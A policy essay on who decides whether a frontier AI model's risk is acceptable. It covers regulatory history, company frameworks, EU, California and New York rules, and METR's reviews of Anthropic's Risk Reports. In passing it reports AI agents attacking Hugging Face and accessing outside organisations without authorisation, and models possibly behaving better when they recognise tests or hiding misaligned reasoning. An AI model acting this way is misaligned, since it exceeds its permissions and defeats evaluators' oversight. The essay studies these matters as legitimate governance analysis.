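A developer that publishes a break-even probability still has to judge whether the true probability is lower, and the people who make that judgement may also want to release the model. American regulators faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when companies and politicians disputed how federal agencies had handled suspected carcinogens such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress asked for a study, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*.

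The study recommended that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment means using the available facts to estimate how much harm a hazard does. Risk management means weighing that harm against economic, political and technical concerns and choosing what to do about it.

The National Research Council was concerned that wanting a particular decision can bias the risk estimate. Assessors often have to fill gaps in the evidence by choosing among plausible assumptions. For example, to estimate the cancer risk from a low dose of a chemical, they may extrapolate from animals that received high doses, and different curves fitted to the same data give different estimates. Someone who already wants to approve the chemical can choose the curve that gives the lowest risk without falsifying anything. The Council warned that even the appearance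 of such influence could undermine the credibility of an assessment and the legitimacy of the decision.

AI assessors have at least as much freedom. They could halve Anthropic's estimate of the risk from novel weapons, for example, just by halving the assumed number of threat actors.

### How far to separate the two

An industry group and some members of Congress wanted a separate scientific body to assess risks for all the agencies. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the aim was to leave policymakers few opportunities to manipulate the results to fit goals they had already chosen.

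The 1983 committee rejected this proposal. It had compared several agencies and found no clear evidence that separating the staff reduced the influence of policy on the science. Separation also had drawbacks, because assessors need to know which options the agency is considering, and decision-makers need to hear from the assessors how uncertain an estimate is. The committee preferred that agencies make written assessments public, have independent scientists review them before acting, and follow standard guidelines on which assumptions to use when evidence is lacking.

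In 1996 the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* added that too strict a separation had encouraged an "unworkably narrow view" of what people need to know about a risk. The US government had spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive material might leak from a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. But many Nevadans had questions that a better estimate of leakage could not resolve, such as whether it was fair to send nuclear waste to a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the national weapons testing site.

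Another of its cases concerns a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio. Neighbours feared that if the definitive risk analysis waited until the test burns, the owners would already have invested too much for the government to refuse permission. An AI developer that fully assesses a model only just before release creates the same problem for itself, because it has already paid for the training.

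The finding that separation made no clear difference may not carry over to AI companies. The committee studied public agencies, which do not earn money from the chemicals they approve. It was stricter about outside reviewers, and wanted to bar people from reviewing a substance if they or their employer had a substantial economic interest in it. By that standard, no employee of an AI developer could review their company's models.

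### The values inside a "low" rating

A more fundamental objection is that nobody can assess a risk without making value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier stages of research, such as classifying ambiguous tissue slides from rats exposed to dioxin.

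If assessors are 90% sure that the risk from a model is low, rating it "low" has a 10% chance of giving false reassurance, and rating it "high" has a 90% chance of raising a false alarm. "Low" is the better choice only if false reassurance is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, they should be at least 99% sure before rating the risk "low". They cannot determine the right ratio by testing the model.

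Benefits can influence a risk rating without anyone mentioning them. A false alarm does harm largely because it delays a model's release, and people go without the model's benefits in the meantime. An assessor who thinks a model is very valuable might therefore accept weaker evidence that its risk is low. A signatory of the EU Code could end up doing this even if the stricter reading is right and the Code forbids openly offsetting risk against benefits.

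Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that assessors should report probabilities and leave the choice to someone else. Rudner had already answered that "the probability is 90%" is itself a claim that someone accepts on incomplete evidence. Rudner was right, but a stated probability is still more transparent than a rating such as "low", because readers cannot see from the rating how confident the assessors had to be.

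The objection also does not make every influence of values legitimate. Douglas distinguishes between using values to decide how much evidence is enough and using them as a substitute for evidence. A developer may require more evidence because a catastrophe would be terrible, but its wish to launch in June is not evidence that the model is safe. The 1983 principle therefore needs only a modest change. The people accountable for the decision could set the required level of confidence before testing begins, and the assessors could then apply it to their findings. A safety margin under the EU Code could serve this purpose if the signatory fixed its size in advance.

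### The deciders compared

| Document | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Does one person answer for safety and product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The company | Not specified | The company | Nobody | Not specified |
| EU Code | An executive outside research and product, if the company follows the model arrangement | Not specified | The company | The European Commission, using its powers under the AI Act | Not for the assessment, under that arrangement |
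| OpenAI | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | The board | Yes, the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Its own experts | The same experts, who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Yes, the chief executive, though a second officer must agree |
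| Microsoft | Its own assessors | Whoever writes the deployment recommendation | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or delegates | The board oversees the process | Not specified |
| Meta | The Director of Alignment and Risk | Not specified | The Chief AI Officer, with the Director | Not specified | Yes, the Chief AI Officer |

Google DeepMind and xAI also decide internally. None of these companies needs an outsider's approval under its framework before it releases a model.

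OpenAI separates the recommendation from the decision more clearly than Meta, where the person who runs the assessments also helps to decide. But according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both assesses the residual risk and advises on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy". That advice requires a view on how much risk is acceptable. If the group reports only its advice, the chief executive cannot tell whether it thinks the risk is small or thinks a larger risk is worth taking.

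A committee also depends on the staff who supply its evidence. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), which summarises press coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Whether this weakened the assessments depends on who now manages the assessors. If they report to the leaders of the projects they assess, the chain shown in the table gives much less protection, even though it is formally unchanged.

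OpenAI's directors have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The company conceded this to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Directors therefore cannot use profit as a reason to accept risk, but they can still consider benefits, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The duty applies to directors, but a designee of the chief executive who is not a director may make the first decision.

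At OpenAI, these decisions are overseen by a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Both bodies can question an executive's judgement, but they usually do so after the company's own staff have decided how to present the evidence.

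### An executive who does not run research or product

Among the documents, the EU Code contains the most detailed plan for separating these roles. Under Measure 8.1, signatories must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. Samwald and colleagues describe a model arrangement with four parts:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the process.
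- The executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates, and have to manage them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and conducts the risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk.
- An internal audit function, with outside help where appropriate, checks the process and reports to the board or independent body.

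The head of product therefore remains responsible for making the product safe but is not allowed to estimate how safe it is. This separation is stricter than anything the 1983 committee recommended for public agencies, but it avoids most of the problems the committee feared because the assessor is still on the same management team and can talk to the people building the model.

The AI Office presumes that a company that adopts this arrangement has met Measure 8.1, but companies may divide the responsibilities differently if that suits their structure. Smaller companies get the same presumption under looser rules, which allow the executive who monitors risk to also run research or product.

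Measure 8.1 also does not assign the final decision or give the chief risk officer a veto. If the company has set a numerical limit and the officer's estimate exceeds it, the company must not proceed. But if the criteria are in words, the head of product could decide that a "moderate" risk is acceptable. Even with a separate job title, the officer may have a financial interest in the launch, because they may own shares that rise in value if it succeeds.

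### Can a company accept risk on the public's behalf?

Even an independent chief risk officer works for the company, while many of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no connection with it. The National Academies trace one argument for public participation to the principle that government should have the consent of the governed. That argument seems at least as strong when a private company imposes the risk, because the public cannot vote out the company's executives.

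Defenders of the companies have a good argument against requiring individual consent to risk. People impose small risks on strangers all the time, as drivers do on pedestrians without asking permission. If everyone had to agree, a single objector could block any new technology, including one that would save many lives. But drivers follow rules made by elected governments and carry insurance for the harm they cause. HSE also sets a stricter limit for members of the public, who have not chosen the risk, than for workers.

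Liability would not fully replace consent either. If Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion at its share sale, caused a $10 trillion catastrophe and a court took everything it had, victims would recover at most 15% of their losses. The hypothetical release has an expected loss of $1 billion, but a company that size would have an expected liability of at most $150 million, so it would weigh all of its own gains against a small part of the public's losses.

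The best survey evidence on what the public wants comes from a poll commissioned by an AI developer, Anthropic (2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. Seventy-one percent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 68% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats.

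Respondents also wanted the benefits of AI, and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for it. When asked to pick the three best ways to ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% included legal liability for companies, 44% included putting safety before growth, and 27% included slowing development.

Anthropic had little reason to want the finding about trust, which makes it more believable. But respondents were asked about decisions on AI in general, and they might answer differently about a specific release with a stated risk and benefit. The survey also covers only Americans, although a catastrophe could harm people anywhere. It is stronger evidence that companies lack a mandate to decide alone than it is for any particular replacement, since no institution had the trust of a majority and the federal government scored only five points higher than the companies.

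Publishing a risk assessment informs the public about a risk but does not give it a say in whether to take that risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's reports let the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high "even if it decides to proceed".

### Proposals to move the decision

A government could make the whole decision about whether to proceed, as the FDA does for many medical devices, or it could set the limit on acceptable risk and let companies apply it. The EU has chosen a third option, which leaves the first decision with companies but lets the European Commission intervene. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that does not comply.

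Anthropic (2026) proposed similar rules for the United States in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The rules would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator to make its own assessment of the risks. If either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, an agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

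This proposal separates assessment from enforcement and does not list benefits among the grounds for avoiding a penalty. It does not define "significant", though, so someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much. It could also make developers' own assessments worse, because a company that candidly reported a significant risk could be fined for it and so would have a new reason to report the risk as low. Relying only on the evaluator's finding would avoid this.

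Outsiders know less than the developer, which is one objection to giving them the decision. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. The 1983 committee made the related point that moving assessors to another organisation would not produce the missing data. Both are reasons to give evaluators access to the models and the unredacted reports, and to expect their estimates to be uncertain too.

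Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Regulators, by contrast, are tempted to be too strict, because people blame them more readily for a disaster than for a delayed benefit. According to the National Academies, the FDA at first resisted faster approval of AIDS treatments, after decades of drugs that turned out to have unacceptable side effects. It created quicker procedures after patients' advocates and doctors became involved. An AI regulator would need to hear from people waiting for the benefits as well as from those who fear the risks.

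The most serious objection is that a government could abuse the power to block models. It might favour one company, or let through a dangerous model that its own military wants. Investors and executives objected to case-by-case decisions after the US government's order on Fable 5 in June. To prevent abuse, Anthropic would require the agency to go to court, treat equally capable models alike and act only on a fixed list of violations, never on its own assessment of risk. These restrictions would make abuse harder, but they would also stop an honest agency from acting on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

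## How outsiders could check a decision that risk is acceptable

Even if companies keep the decision to release a model, outsiders can check how they made it. In the invented release from the earlier sections, the developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and $50 billion of benefits, and goes ahead. That decision could go wrong in four places:

- The procedure. The developer may have skipped a test that its framework requires. To find out, an outsider needs the framework and the company's records, but no expertise in biology or hacking.
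- The risk estimate. The developer may have followed every step and still got the probability wrong. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion, twice the benefits.
- The benefit claim. If customers would get 99% of the benefits from a rival anyway, the release adds only $500 million, which is less than the expected loss of $1 billion.
- The weighing. Both figures may be right and the decision still unreasonable, for instance if the developer refused to release a safer and more useful model last year, or treats an irreversible catastrophe like an ordinary business loss.

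Most existing checks cover the procedure or the risk estimate. The table compares the EU's rules, Anthropic's own arrangements, two state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

| Check | Procedure | Risk estimate | Benefit claim | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Yes | Yes | Only if the company relied on benefits | Yes, as part of whether the risk is acceptable |
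| Public summary under the EU Code | Hardly | In outline | No | No |
| Independent evaluators under the EU Code | No | Yes, through tests of the model | No | No |
| External review of an Anthropic Risk Report | Partly | Yes | Not among the listed topics | Not among the listed topics |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | In summary | No | No |
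| FTC | No | If a company misleads consumers about safety | Possibly | Possibly, for harm to consumers |

### What the AI Office and the public receive

Companies that sign the EU Code justify their decision that the risk is acceptable to the AI Office in the Model Report, under Measure 7.2. They must normally send the report by the time they put the model on the market. Measure 7.7 lets them redact only what national security law requires, so the AI Office sees commercial secrets that journalists and rivals would not. They must also update the report if something materially undermines their justification, such as a serious incident or a much better method of testing. They must send an update at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions.

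The AI Office can also ask signatories for the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, which they keep track of for this purpose under Measure 10.1. These records may be the best way for anyone in Europe to find out whether benefits affected a decision. If executives accepted a "moderate" risk because they expected large sales, a complete record would include that reason. But executives who know that a regulator may read the record have an incentive to leave it out.

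The public gets much less. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to publish a summary of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but Measure 10.2 does not expressly require the reasons for finding the risk acceptable. A reader might learn that a model is in a developer's second-highest cyber tier and that the developer blocks certain requests, but might not learn that the developer estimated the risk at 1 in 160,000 against a limit of 1 in 100,000.

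Outside evaluators are supposed to make up for some of this. The Code generally requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model, meaning evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. Appendix 3.5 exempts the "similarly safe or safer" models described earlier. It also exempts a developer that started looking early and still could not find a qualified evaluator, but the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, though it leaves the AI Office to judge how hard the developer looked.

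Under Measure 7.4, the signatory attaches any available external reports to the Model Report and explains why it chose the evaluator, or why it used none. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. But their job is to test what the model can do and how it behaves. They could find that a model helps novices with 30% of the steps in making a weapon, and never consider whether that risk is acceptable or what benefits the model has.

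### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

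Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in late August the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can issue another, and the company then risks a fine. According to Mätzler, the AI Office also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

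The Commission then turned to two incidents from the summer, the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

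*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

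Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them. The questions that have become public are about the risk estimate and the procedure, not about how a company decided that its remaining risk was acceptable or whether benefits influenced that decision. The Commission may have asked about this privately, and it can already read signatories' justifications in their Model Reports. It is also reasonable for the Commission to start with incidents that did real damage.

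The investigations may also settle how much of a company's internal work the Commission can examine. The AI Act exempts research, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubted in October whether the Act covers the two incidents, since both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Act does not cover such incidents, the Commission might be able to examine a model that a company sells but not a more dangerous one that it keeps for its own researchers, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

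The AI Office's capacity also limits outside checks. Some months before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results. That would greatly improve the check on risk estimates, but checking benefits would take different staff, such as economists and doctors.

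### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic says in its policy that it will work towards regular public reviews of its Risk Reports, and calls the practice an experiment. For now, it has to get a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. A "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The redactions are heavy enough to require a review if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each determine that a report is this heavily redacted.

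A report on a highly capable model therefore needs no review if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it. This is reasonable because anyone can then review it. It is less clear why a heavily redacted report on a slightly less capable model should also need none. The trust can request a review in that case, but the review may be private. In August, Anthropic did not think it had a highly capable model, so it had not yet had to commission a review under the two conditions.

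Anthropic sets strict rules on who may review. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, particularly with how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Reviewers see the report with almost no redactions and may publish criticism of the company's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

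Timing weakens the review as a check on a particular decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report and made their decision. Anthropic hopes to have future reviews finish before the board sees the report.

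In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. This list does not include benefits, but a reviewer could still raise them, because the claim that benefits justify the risks is surely a key one. However, a reviewer chosen for their knowledge of dangerous capabilities may not know the value of faster drug design. Anthropic also asks reviewers to apply a "balancing test", but only to the redactions, where they consider whether it has fairly balanced its own interests against society's interest in transparency.

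Anthropic also promises to commission a third party about once a year to check whether the company kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report contains a risk-benefit determination without assessing whether it makes sense.

Anthropic's employees can also check the decision. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, they can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. They know more than any outsider, though many presumably own shares in the company.

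### METR's reviews

When a company cooperates, an outside reviewer can find weaknesses in its case that risk is low. In March 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

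METR disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour that came to light elsewhere, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so METR suspected that the tests had missed more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate this further, along with whether the model disguised misaligned reasoning.

METR was more critical in May, when it published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR did not think the February report adequately supported Anthropic's "very low" rating, and it attributed most of the problem to the survey of 16 employees behind that rating.

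In the survey, 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 privately put the chance at 1% or at 40%. Most people would not call a 40% chance of reaching that ability a very low risk.

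Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It also noted that Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. The survey's wording might also have influenced the answers. Employees were told that the survey would help rule ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, in or out, and one table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

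METR also found a gap in the argument itself, which better survey answers would not have closed. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up dramatically if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. In March it had likewise written that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A record of public use is good evidence about whether a released model is safe, but it isn't available when deciding whether to release one. A reviewer given the same arguments the day before release would have had to be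 less sure, and METR writes that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

METR showed Anthropic its objections in March and a draft review in April. It then wrote a second version to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, chiefly acknowledging the missing answer. That version dropped two objections but kept the criticisms of the survey's design. By the August Risk Report, Anthropic also had results from its CoBench test, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. METR reviewed the section on automated research again that summer.

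METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review. Anthropic made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic redact sensitive information but not block a review.

The reviews covered only two kinds of risk. METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons or the four pages on benefits, and it says it lacks the expertise to judge some questions about those weapons. Critics such as thezvi have criticized Anthropic's conclusion that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", but no reviewer with access to the company's private evidence seems to have published an assessment of that conclusion.

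### State laws and the FTC

Some American states have made publication compulsory. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and how they review those assessments and their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They also give the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

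Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this definition sets a minimum size for the harm but not an acceptable probability.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework. This is an improvement because it makes voluntary procedures enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that promised to release a model only if its benefits were at least ten times the expected loss would risk a penalty if it broke that rule, while one that promised only to "consider" benefits would risk almost nothing. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk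 and how the company manages it, but has no matching rule for exaggerated claims about benefits.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, New York's RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. To decide what was unreasonable, a court might have had to compare the risk with the model's benefits or with the cost of making it safer. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition.

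Neither state's law requires a company to justify a risk by its benefits, or to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Someone who reads every document that SB 53 makes public can check whether a company did what it promised and get a rough idea of what its risk assessment found, but may still not know why the company went ahead.

The FTC has a legal test that includes benefits. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

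The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Under federal law, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In an unfairness case, the FTC would therefore have to compare harms with benefits, and the company would have to produce evidence for the benefits it claimed. A deception case would depend on whether the company's statements about safety misled consumers.

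The FTC's test would be poorly suited to checking a decision about catastrophic risk, because it is about harm to consumers and most victims of a catastrophe might never have been customers. The FTC has not said that it will apply the test to any company's decision to release a model. If regulators use published safety reports mainly as evidence of deception, companies will have a reason to publish less.

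### What a developer would have to disclose

Outsiders would need at least the eight disclosures in the table to check all four parts of a decision. The right-hand column compares them with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a fairly demanding example because few developers have published as much.

| Disclosure | February 2026 Risk Report |
|---|---|
| The options compared, such as a general release, a restricted release, a delay and no release | Missing, because Anthropic judged its activities as a whole |
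| The probability and size of each harm, as ranges, with the period and baseline | Ratings in words, for Anthropic's own risk and for the whole industry |
| The evidence, and the results that would have changed the rating | Much of the evidence and some cut-offs, but METR had to get the survey questions privately |
| The safeguards rejected, with their cost and the risk each would have removed | A discussion of broader biology filters, without figures |
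| The size of each benefit, who receives it, and how much of it people would get anyway | Three kinds of benefit beyond what the rest of the industry provides, without an estimate of their size |
| The rule for weighing, and when the company adopted it | Missing |
| Who assessed the risk, who decided, what they stood to gain and who objected | The policy names who decides, but METR saw an internal review that the public did not |
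| What the company withheld, and which outsiders have seen it | METR describes the private evidence it saw on automated research |

Anthropic did best on the evidence about risk, so METR could object to something as specific as the 50% answer option. Nobody can object as precisely to the benefits chapter or to the weighing of risks against benefits.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. Attackers can use a list of rejected safeguards to find weaknesses, and a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon is dangerous in itself. But these reasons apply only to information about risks. Companies could more safely publish their estimates of benefits, such as how much time a model saves programmers, and the rule they use to compare benefits with harm, yet they currently disclose least about these.

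Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold an estimate of the benefits, since an honest one might reveal expected sales or a rival's likely launch date. A company could publish ranges and give the exact figures to a reviewer who has agreed to keep them confidential, as Anthropic already does with evidence about risk. The reviewer would need to know something about economics or medicine as well as AI.

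Like other acceptance criteria, the rule for weighing risks against benefits is most useful if the company publishes it before the model exists. Outsiders can then see whether the company changes the rule later, and ask why.

With these disclosures, critics could argue about specific numbers. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical release adds the four safeguards from the earlier sections and publishes a central risk estimate of 1 in 160,000 and a pessimistic one of 1 in 16,000. The expected loss at the pessimistic end is $625 million. The developer expects a rival to launch an equally good model in three months, so it counts only $12.5 billion of the year's $50 billion in benefits as coming from its own release. A year earlier, it published a rule that benefits must be at least ten times the pessimistic expected loss. The benefits it counts are twenty times that loss, so it goes ahead.

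A critic with evidence that the rival will launch in two weeks could point out that the release then adds only about $1.9 billion, roughly three times the loss, when the developer's own rule requires ten times. A biologist who thinks the pessimistic estimate should be 1 in 5,000 would calculate a loss of $2 billion, and the release would fail the rule again. The developer could answer both with evidence. Someone else might accept every figure but object that ten times is far too little for a catastrophe nobody can undo. No test of the model could settle that objection, but the developer would have to defend its choice of ten in public, including to people who will never use its model.
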